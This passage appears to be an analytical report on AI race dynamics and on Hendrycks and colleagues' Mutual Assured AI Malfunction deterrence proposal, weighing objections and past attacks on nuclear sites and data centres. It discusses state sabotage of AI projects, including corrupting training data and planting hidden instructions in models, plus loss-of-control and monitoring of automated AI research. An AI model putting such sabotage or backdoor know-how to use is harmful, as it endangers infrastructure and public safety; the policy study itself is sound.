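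Now suppose one state is ahead and would win 88% of the time if both paused. The leader does best to pause whether or not the laggard races, but the laggard does best to race, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". A pact between unequal states would therefore need to offer the weaker one more than its small chance of winning, or threaten it with a penalty.

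### How much caution states take

Conitzer's players can only start or abstain, and *r* is fixed. In the older model of *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), no team abstains, but each chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team whose capability minus *s* is highest builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, so when μ is small, lowering *s* matters more to winning than capability does. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

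If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), where *e* is the teams' enmity, or zero once μ reaches *en*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. So even if states refuse to stop, they could reduce the danger by merging projects or giving each other less to fear from defeat.

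The model also suggests that some kinds of inspection could increase the risk. If two teams with maximum enmity learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%. A leader that is far ahead can be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues model knowledge of capabilities, not compliance. An inspector who reported only whether a state had kept to a limit could provide the assurance that a Stag Hunt needs without revealing how close the race was.

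### What a single decision leaves out

States would make many decisions over months or years, and each could respond to what the other had done, which can make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they can hold to a safe pace, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can last. The safe pace can hold because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

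The threat works only if a firm finds out about a breach soon enough. When firms can hide new models until release, a firm that cheats has time to build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At some intermediate levels of risk, pacing then continues only if the delay in detection is short. A limit on automated AI research would face the same problem wherever companies use unreleased models.

The threat also deters a country only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out. Abraham and colleagues add repeated rounds to their model, but the game ends when AGI arrives. The more likely each round is to be the last, the less a country has to fear from later punishment. Cooperation could therefore weaken just as RSI becomes feasible.

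Conitzer's model also leaves out sabotage, which a state might prefer to racing or abstaining, and the companies that do most of the research, which may want something different from their governments. In practice, RSI may come through a long series of small steps, with no single moment at which anyone starts it. Conitzer suggests that people could create such a moment by defining a clear red line. The Beijing clause does not define one, because it allows any number of small approved improvements.

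The value of *r* is the hardest to estimate. Conitzer worries that the story of the house makes the danger sound too familiar, because tenants know what a fire does but nobody yet understands the risks of RSI. Two governments with the same evidence could honestly disagree about whether *r* is above or below 1.

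## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that falls behind in AI can also try to stop the leader's project, an option that Conitzer's game leaves out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a system of deterrence on this option, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no great power will make a bid for AI dominance if every great power knows that its rivals can and will sabotage one.

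Hendrycks and colleagues first reject three other strategies. They think leaving AI companies unregulated would put dangerous abilities within reach of enemies and terrorists, and that a government crash project to win a monopoly would provoke an attack. They expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because no state could verify that the others had stopped. They think states would break a moratorium treaty unless it was backed by force. The Venice scientists would have relied on loss of market access, whereas under MAIM, states threaten the AI project itself.

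### Why a rival would not wait

Suppose the United States starts a crash project to build superintelligence and China is too far behind to catch up. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that the United States would then either keep control of the system or lose it. If it kept control, it could use the system against China, perhaps even to defeat China's nuclear deterrent. If it lost control, every country would be in danger. China therefore has reason to intervene whichever outcome it expects, even if its leaders don't believe the warnings about loss of control.

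Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They add that even US allies would have reason for alarm, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

The following calculation expresses the argument in Conitzer's notation, but it is an extension that none of these authors made. State A starts a project. State B, which cannot join the race, suffers expected damage *r* from the project and an additional loss *L* from falling under A's power. With *r* at 0.75 and *L* at 1, B loses 1.75 by waiting. Suppose sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping A and exposes B to an expected loss of 0.5 from retaliation. B's expected loss is then 0.5 plus a fifth of 1.75, or 0.85, so it prefers sabotage.

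If A foresees this, it will expect less from starting alone. Instead of gaining 0.25, it has a one-in-five chance of that gain, worth 0.05, and a four-in-five chance of losing what it spent on the project. If that loss would exceed about 0.06, A does better to abstain, and B never has to attack. But the threat works only if B can carry it out. If sabotage had only a 20% chance of working, B would lose 1.9 by trying it, more than by waiting, and A could ignore the threat.

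Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the possible outcomes of an American crash project. If China sabotages it, the conflict escalates. Otherwise, either country might pull ahead, and the leader might or might not control its AI. They consider severe escalation the typical result and human extinction the worst foreseeable one. Even if the United States stayed ahead, kept control and never built a decisive weapon, China would treat the attempt as a serious provocation.

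### From detection to restraint

Deterrence by threat of sabotage starts with espionage. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks argued that no state could keep a crash project secret, because satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. A government would still need spies or inspectors to find out whether AI systems had taken over the research inside.

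The worried state then warns its rival with what Hendrycks calls a "conditional threat of sabotage", which the state carries out only if the rival goes ahead. Both sides have to know about the threat and know that the other knows. Otherwise the rival might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

If the rival continues, the state can climb an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses. Hendrycks and colleagues give a five-stage example.

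| Stage | Kind of action |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on AI developers and their facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing models or secretly degrading their training |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupting data centres or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

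They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an outside analysis of the proposal, notes that they present such attacks as a last resort.

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that each step also serves as a signal to the rival. An early, limited response shows the rival that it has crossed a line and that worse may follow. Covert sabotage is a poor signal, because a victim that mistakes it for an ordinary technical fault loses time but receives no warning.

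Ideally, no state escalates beyond espionage. The Center for AI Safety newsletter suggests that the threat of sabotage alone could be enough, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* contrasts mutual deterrence, under which both states slow down, with an ordinary race, in which a state speeds up its own work while trying to slow its adversary.

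In their September 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence altogether. States could reserve their most severe threats for the riskiest methods, which would give a rival a reason to choose safer ones. A rival that wanted to continue regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it also refused to negotiate or let anyone see what it was doing, other states would have strong evidence that it was seeking dominance.

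### What would provoke sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter any "destabilizing AI project", meaning a bid for strategic monopoly or a project that risks losing control of AI. More specifically, they want to deter an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja quote the original definition of this term, "fully autonomous AI research and development", which expressly excludes today's AI-assisted research.

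Research under human supervision falls outside that definition. Hendrycks and colleagues want close monitoring wherever AI automates AI research, and they say that meaningful human inspection would greatly slow a recursion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not meet the definition, because people there still set priorities and approve results. Hendrycks and Khoja give a clear example of what would meet it, a state whose huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation entirely by itself.

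A laboratory where people approve changes they no longer understand would be a harder case. The Beijing clause would permit it, but under MAIM the rival decides whether to tolerate the project, and it can disregard approvals it considers a formality. Even careful supervision would not protect the laboratory if the rival did not know or believe that it was happening.

Superpowers would respond differently to different dangerous AI abilities. In the interview, Hendrycks said that skill in designing biological weapons would probably not lead them to sabotage each other, because both want to keep such weapons from terrorists, but that some hacking abilities might. He expected more trouble from AI that could locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would weaken nuclear deterrence. Data centres that only run consumer services should be safe from sabotage.

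Hendrycks and colleagues do not rule out a recursion forever, but they say humanity should attempt one only after extensive preparation, in a controlled setting and without the pressure of a race. In the interview, Hendrycks suggested that states might accept a project with clear sharing of benefits or a more multilateral structure, but only much later.

A state that accepted these terms could keep its commercial AI and supervised research, but would give up the closed loop and the hope of a monopoly. It would also have to leave its most valuable data centres open to attack, which is a larger concession than the Beijing scientists asked for.

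Hendrycks and Khoja made the threshold easier to change. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. If the recursion turned out to be much faster, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier threshold with a wider margin of safety. They consider "AGI" too vague to serve as a threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja also see advantages in leaving the exact line unclear, and want states to combine some ambiguity with regular talks about what each would do. American generals have similarly suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be. Ambiguity partly avoids the specification problem, because a company that can game a published test cannot be sure of staying just below a rival's tolerance. But a state doing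 only permitted research could not be sure it was safe from sabotage either.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither dares to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar shared vulnerability in AI. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes that the United States was the only nuclear power for about four years before the Soviet Union caught up. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attempts at an AI monopoly to give way to a standoff too.

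Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the acronym MAIM was largely an allusion to MAD and that AI would not simply repeat nuclear history. The main difference is that nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables its rival's project before the rival can finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and say critics are wrong to judge MAIM as a system of retaliation.

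A threat to retaliate is credible only if the state would know who attacked it and have weapons left to fire. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM requires neither. A government may hold back because it expects someone to sabotage its project, even if it could never prove who did it. But sabotage has to work before the rival's AI becomes powerful enough to defeat it, whereas a nuclear submarine can take days to fire. MAIM therefore depends more than MAD on good intelligence about the rival's progress.

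The punishment is also much milder than under MAD, which threatens whole societies. Most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder threaten only machines, data and electricity. A state could therefore carry out a MAIM threat without starting a nuclear war, though the victim might still escalate.

MAIM would exist alongside MAD and partly protect it by keeping any one state from using superintelligence to escape nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. They do not expect MAIM to last as long as MAD has.

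### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should agree not to fortify their largest AI data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The two countries did so because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. Even so, a rumour that a state was building one might convince its rivals that it was preparing a bid for dominance.

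Hendrycks and colleagues also want to limit the harm if deterrence fails. They advise states to put large data centres in remote areas, as nuclear powers put missile silos far from major cities. In the interview, Hendrycks pointed out that an attack on a power plant would be more provocative if the plant also supplied a city. They also advise states to improve their ability to disrupt AI projects with cyberattacks, so that they need not resort to missiles. This makes sense if a cyberattack would replace a missile strike, but a government with an easier way to attack might also use it when it would otherwise have waited.

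Greater transparency would help states tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. In the launch post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks suggests that states could demand it by using their ability to sabotage one another's projects as leverage. A government that refused inspectors would face a greater risk of attack. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which former Cold War opponents let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory.

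AI might eventually do some of the inspecting, by examining the code inside a data centre and reporting only whether the project complied, without revealing trade or military secrets. This could ease the trade-off between proof and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, but Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative. One reader of the launch post objected that the inspected state would know how the program worked and would control the data it received, so the program would have to resist deception by a very capable opponent.

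States could gradually move from unilateral to joint measures, replacing some of the spying with verification and some of the sabotage with off-switches that several states control together. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize this transition more than the original paper does. They say the simplest form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They doubt that governments will rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and hope that the danger of sabotage will provide one.

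### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

MAIM can work only against a government that has something to lose and can weigh the consequences. Terrorists might not be deterred by threats to a data centre, so the paper's second part, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. Nonproliferation has three branches. Compute security means tracking advanced chips and preventing smuggling, information security protects the files that contain powerful models, and AI security covers safeguards against misuse and loss of control.

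The launch post suggests treating advanced chips much like nuclear material, with ownership records, inspections and tamper-evident cameras that watch data centres around the clock. These measures could also support MAIM, because a state that knows where its rival's chips are is more likely to find a secret project. But Hendrycks distinguishes between denying chips to terrorists and denying them to powerful states, and the paper concentrates on terrorists. Superpowers could cooperate on keeping chips from terrorists even while competing with each other.

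Nonproliferation calls for tighter security than deterrence does. The launch post puts much more weight on stopping terrorists and disloyal insiders than on stopping a superpower's intelligence service. Hendrycks argued in the interview that protection against superpowers would take years, drive away staff and make the standoff less stable. A company would thus need defences strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough for a rival government to get through. It would probably struggle to hit that level reliably, especially as AI gets better at both attack and defence.

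The third part, competitiveness, gives states other ways to gain strength. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own AI chips, partly because an invasion of Taiwan could cut off its main supply. They also call for more drone production, legal rules for AI agents, and measures to keep automation from causing political unrest. In the interview, Hendrycks described robotics, chips and drones as areas where countries could keep competing without racing to superintelligence. This would make restraint easier to accept, because a state that gave up a closed loop could still pursue many of AI's economic and military benefits.

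### A description and a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the "default regime", which suggests that it already exists. They are more cautious elsewhere, writing in the launch post that the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic, and in the paper's answers to common questions that it "may soon exist" between major powers. They also say in those answers that the paper does not advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities, just as analysing MAD was not a call for nuclear war.

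Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the proposal's central claim as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* instead calls the paper "a call to action" and urges policymakers to carry it out.

MAIM is partly a description and partly a proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already vulnerable, since they can spy on and damage one another's AI projects, and predict that fear of superintelligence will lead them to do so. They then recommend clear warnings, exposed data centres and, eventually, inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja separate the description from the proposal more sharply than the original paper does. They describe the default as "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states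 attack without agreed signals or limits, and present MAIM as a way to make it more orderly.

In March 2025 that system did not yet exist. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the interview described where the world might be later, and that China was probably not yet thinking in these terms. A threat cannot deter a government that does not know about it, so the vulnerability alone could not make MAIM work.

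## Whether threats of sabotage would deter: objections, replies and precedents

Most critics of MAIM accept that a state would want to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence, but they doubt that threatening to sabotage the project would deter the rival. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI, turned standard deterrence theory into a checklist. The threatening state has to draw a line that its rival cannot get round, explain it, and see when the rival crosses it. It needs the means and the will to respond, and the response must harm the rival more than crossing the line could benefit it. The rival's leaders must also weigh harms and benefits to some extent.

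The checklist leaves out assurance. A state that expects sabotage whether or not it holds back has no reason to hold back.

### A line that both sides can recognise

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), object that AI development has no single, unmistakable event comparable to a nuclear launch. A state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic called salami slicing. Abecassis adds that a model trained just to program well will probably also be better at AI research, so a company could unintentionally reach the point that would justify an attack.

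Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. Courts enforce laws that demand "reasonable" conduct without defining it. Delaney, who later laid out the arguments on both sides, writes that it is unclear exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never fire.

These examples show that a state can be vague about how it will respond. But radar can detect a jet and witnesses can tell a court what happened, while a government watching a foreign AI company may not know what the company has done.

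The company figures published in 2026 make this harder in one respect. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. The size of the fleet would have set such a project apart in early 2025, but the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 alone involved more than a thousand agents. The line now depends on whether the research is "fully automated", meaning that people no longer direct it.

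The published figures do not answer that question, because no value on Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads marks the point when people stop steering. AI could lead 95% of a company's work while people still choose every project, or 60% while one small team runs a closed loop.

Even if two states agreed on a number, measurement errors could lead one to attack a permitted project or act too late. Suppose the line is 80% and a rival's spies can estimate the share to within 15 percentage points. To be certain that the company has crossed the line, the rival must wait for an estimate of 95%, when the true share could already be 100%. If it wants to be certain of acting in time, it must act at an estimate of 65%, when the true share could be as low as 50%.

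The figures help outsiders follow the trend, and a company that suddenly stopped publishing them would attract attention. But they are better evidence that companies are approaching the line than that any company has crossed it.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can see both far more easily. But a state would have to give up more, because the same chips are also used in medicine, commerce and ordinary science. This line is also less useful once companies have enough chips to automate their research, since limiting new data centres does not stop them from using existing ones for that purpose.

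### Noticing in time

Automated AI research is software work that a company can do in its existing data centres, without new fuel, a test site or specialised plant. When a company first lets its agents choose their own experiments, its staff, chips and power use may stay much the same. The only change might be in which decisions the agents can make without asking anyone.

An established company that automated the work it already does would therefore have neither the desert data centre nor the missing researchers that Hendrycks expected to give away a crash project. Moving chips from customers to research might show up indirectly as higher prices or slower service, but so might a chip shortage or an ordinary training run.

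A rival would need information from inside an AI company. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could get this, because security at most AI companies is lax and intelligence agencies are already inclined to spy on foreign technology. Spies may therefore be able to establish how a company works, since a stolen log of who approved each experiment would reveal more than any satellite image.

Establishing how dangerous the work is would be harder. Abecassis notes that developers themselves cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and that better tools can make a model more capable after training. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Even with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company had sped up, so a foreign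 intelligence service with only fragments of stolen information would probably do worse.

Writers also disagree about how long a rival would have to respond. Abecassis warns that a closed loop could produce superintelligence before anyone could identify it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. According to Delaney, MAIM is most plausible if AI progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, the rival finds out too late, and if it is very slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, so the rival has no need to attack.

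Climbing an escalation ladder uses up some of the time a government has to act. Suppose it needs two months to confirm that a loop has started, one to decide what to do, and three to give a warning and see whether a limited cyberattack works. If the loop takes nine months to produce a decisive advantage, three months remain for stronger measures. If the loop takes four months, it produces that advantage before the government knows whether its first attack worked.

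Inspectors could shorten the first stage. But Abecassis calls demanding inspections under threat of sabotage circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach that it could detect only with the inspections. The state could instead threaten to respond to something visible, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. But a government might refuse in order to protect ordinary military secrets, so its rival could attack a harmless project. Inspections agreed in advance would avoid this problem, and would make the threat of sabotage more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

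### Damage that lasts

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would not be worth the punishment. The milder steps on MAIM's ladder are forms of denial. Denial is usually less provocative than punishment, but it deters a determined state only if sabotage is very likely to stop the project.

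It is unclear what a saboteur would have to destroy. A uranium-enrichment plant depends on thousands of precise centrifuges, which a state must make or smuggle in one by one. AI chips are also hard to make, but they are standard products that a government can move from one use to another. Suppose a country uses 20% of its AI computing power for research and the rest for customers. If an attack destroys 60% of the total, the government could assign the remaining 40% to research, which would then have twice as much as before.

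Lost chips can also be replaced while factories keep producing them. If deliveries kept up the almost fourfold yearly growth implied by Genewein and colleagues' figures, a country that lost 90% of its AI computing power would have as much as before in about six months. After a year, it would be only about two and a half months behind where it would have been without the loss. Attacking the chip factories would do longer-lasting damage, but most of the best AI chips come from Taiwan, so the attacker would have to strike a third party and might start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

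The models are even easier to protect. A model made of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Destroying the data centre that trained it achieves little if a copy exists elsewhere. Sabotaging the training may not achieve much more, because developers save their progress and can return to an earlier version. They may lose only an hour's work if they notice a fault within an hour, but three weeks' work if a saboteur corrupts the training data and nobody notices for that long.

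Know-how is normally slow to replace because people carry it in their heads. But a model that can do the work of AI researchers contains much of their skill, and its owner can copy it. Sabotage therefore becomes less effective once a state has automated AI research, the step that MAIM is supposed to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that AI companies currently depend on enormous, hot data centres that they cannot easily move underground, and on supply chains that a powerful state could interrupt for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research. Delaney adds that a saboteur might plant hidden instructions in a model, or merely claim to have done so. If the victim no longer trusted its AI to run weapons or networks, it would struggle to turn a technical lead into military power. Restoring a saved copy would solve this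 only if the victim knew which copies were clean.

These replies make it plausible that sabotage could seriously delay an AI project, but not that it could halt one permanently. States may also fix the vulnerabilities the replies describe. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

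### What earlier attacks achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, so past attacks on nuclear sites are a reasonable test of how long sabotage can delay a programme. Attacks on data centres in 2026 are more direct evidence, but the record is much shorter.

| Date | Target | Damage | Delay or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | Iraq's Osirak reactor | Israeli aircraft destroyed it before it began operating | Iraq never rebuilt it but started a larger secret enrichment programme |
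| About 2009 to 2010 | Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | The Stuxnet worm damaged about 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates range from almost none to about two years |
| June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in Iran | Israeli and American attacks damaged all three sites | An early US intelligence estimate was a few months; the Pentagon later said one to two years |
| March 2026 | Three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Iranian drones hit two and damaged a third | Two sites were still mostly offline after six months |
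| October 2026 | Three Yandex data centres in Russia | Ukrainian drones disrupted services across the country | Russia will struggle to replace the AI chips |

Israel's strike on Osirak destroyed the reactor, as intended. But Iraq moved its nuclear work to secret sites and spent far more on it, and historians still argue about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. The programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors dismantled it.

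Stuxnet shows how hard it is to damage a whole system at once. According to Abecassis, it broke only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. The centrifuges were similar machines at a single plant, whereas AI companies spread their work over several sites and types of chip, and can cut the power when they notice an attack.

The 2025 attacks were far more destructive, but Iran's highly enriched uranium, the most portable part of the programme, may have survived. Before the attacks, the International Atomic Energy Agency had counted more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Afterwards it could not verify where the material was, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency's inspectors. By the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

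Iraq never built a nuclear weapon, and Iran had not built one by June 2025, so repeated delays can add up. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM hold for some years, which the nuclear record suggests is possible. But attacks also drove the work into places where outsiders saw less of it. That would be a greater problem for MAIM, since an AI project is already harder to observe than an enrichment plant.

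For years before the attacks, Iran enriched uranium to increasingly high levels without assembling a bomb. The threat of attack may have deterred it from taking the last step but not from getting very close. A state could similarly stay just short of a line on automated AI research by automating 90% of the work and leaving a few people in charge.

The 2026 attacks show that data centres are fragile and that their work can easily move elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes the attack on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Water used to fight fires caused some of the damage, according to Fortune (2026). More than six months later, MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain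 were still mostly offline.

Connor Martin notes in *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that AWS could not recover data held only at two of the damaged facilities. But most customers resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI company with copies of its models could do the same if it had enough chips elsewhere.

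The Yandex sites in Russia held three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which are hard for Russia to replace because of American export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that one attack took several parts of a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga offline. The same attack would probably delay a country with plenty of chips for much less time. Sabotage may therefore deter the leading state less than it deters states that are behind, although MAIM is mainly supposed to restrain the leader.

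The attacks may also affect investment. Martin reports that a huge AI campus planned for the United Arab Emirates, which Iran had threatened, was under review. A private company may abandon a site if insurance becomes too expensive, but a government that considers superintelligence essential to its survival could pay for the site itself.

None of these attacks was meant to stop automated AI research. Iran and Ukraine were each already at war, and Ukraine was retaliating for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The attacks show that states will attack data centres in wartime, but not that a state would start a war to enforce a limit on AI.

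### A threat that is believed

The nuclear precedents also involved targets that could not respond with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. Sabotaging an American or Chinese AI project today would mean attacking a country that has nuclear weapons.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the victim of sabotage could deter it. In 2018 the American government said it might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that did enough damage, so China would have to consider that risk before attacking an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as proof that ambiguous threats can work. If they are right, the warnings should also discourage sabotage.

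Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, criticised MAIM in a 2025 commentary. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war.

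These objections apply most strongly to missile attacks. States already spy on one another and break into foreign networks, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. They also expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. The wars of 2026 have already made attacks on data centres less unusual. A small, covert cyberattack is therefore quite believable, though a campaign large enough to stop a superpower's AI research is much less so.

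A believable threat could still be too weak to deter. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. If those losses were equal, the state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that continues must also pay to protect its project and would expose itself to harsher measures.

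Their answer works only if the extra losses are large compared with the prize. Suppose sabotage has an 80% chance of success, and the racing state loses *c* if it succeeds and gains *G* if it fails. The state does better to race whenever 0.2*G* exceeds 0.8*c*, or *G* is more than four times *c*. If sabotage is 95% likely to succeed, *G* must be more than nineteen times *c* for racing to be the better choice. A government that expected permanent supremacy might think the prize was that large. If so, only near-certain sabotage or severe punishment would deter it, and severe punishment brings back the danger of war.

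Governments may be more cautious than this calculation suggests. Abecassis notes that leaders might refuse to risk an enormous investment on a small chance of success, even when the average result looks favourable. But leaders who think a rival is about to dominate them may take risks they would normally reject. The calculation also assumes that the winner controls its AI. If leaders believed that success could bring disaster, *G* would be smaller and a milder threat would be enough to deter them.

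### What happened in exercises

Tabletop exercises offer some evidence about how people might respond. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI, some teams play governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

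These outcomes support Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that a lagging state might attack, but give less support to the idea that attacks would stop the race. In the exercises Abecassis had encountered, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly while both kept developing AI, though more slowly. Abecassis had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development altogether, but warns that the sample is small.

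RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which China has a crash AI programme and an American company asks the US government for support. The participants had to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claims about its technology were accurate, and they debated how a Chinese lead in AGI would endanger the United States. A real government deciding whether to attack would face the same questions.

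Such exercises cannot measure the chance of an attack, because the players risk nothing by starting a war and the organisers' assumptions partly determine whether sabotage works. They are more useful for showing which decisions the players find difficult.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash identify the conditions that make a preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds the probability of war low overall. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

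This is close to the opposite of what MAIM requires, which is a lagging state ready to attack the leader. In the RAND analysis, the greater danger would come later, when the leader attacks a rival that is about to catch up. A lagging state that had not attacked the leader could then be attacked itself.

### Leaving a restrained state alone

A threat deters only to the extent that holding back makes an attack less likely. If a state faces an 80% chance of sabotage when it races and a 10% chance when it holds back, it can avoid most of the risk by holding back. If the chance is still 60% when it holds back, it gains little protection and might prefer to race, because success could at least allow it to defend itself.

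Under MAIM, it is hard to reassure a state that it will not be attacked if it complies. The state must leave its largest data centres exposed, while its rival keeps the tools to attack them. The line between permitted and forbidden research is unclear, so the state cannot be sure that its permitted research looks harmless. Covert sabotage also resembles ordinary technical failure, so a state that complied and then suffered a series of unexplained faults might conclude that its rival was attacking anyway.

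Mazarr and the other RAND critics fear that constant suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other obsessively for a moment that neither could identify. A state that thought it could finish building superintelligence before an attack would also have reason to hurry, because success might let it prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They also think warnings, talks and inspections would reduce those dangers. This is a good defence of those measures, but states could adopt them without threatening to sabotage one another.

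Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and protect their data centres so that neither could hope to disable the other's AI in a single attack. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack, not on a standing threat to attack first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, also of RAND, similarly recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow progress towards AGI.

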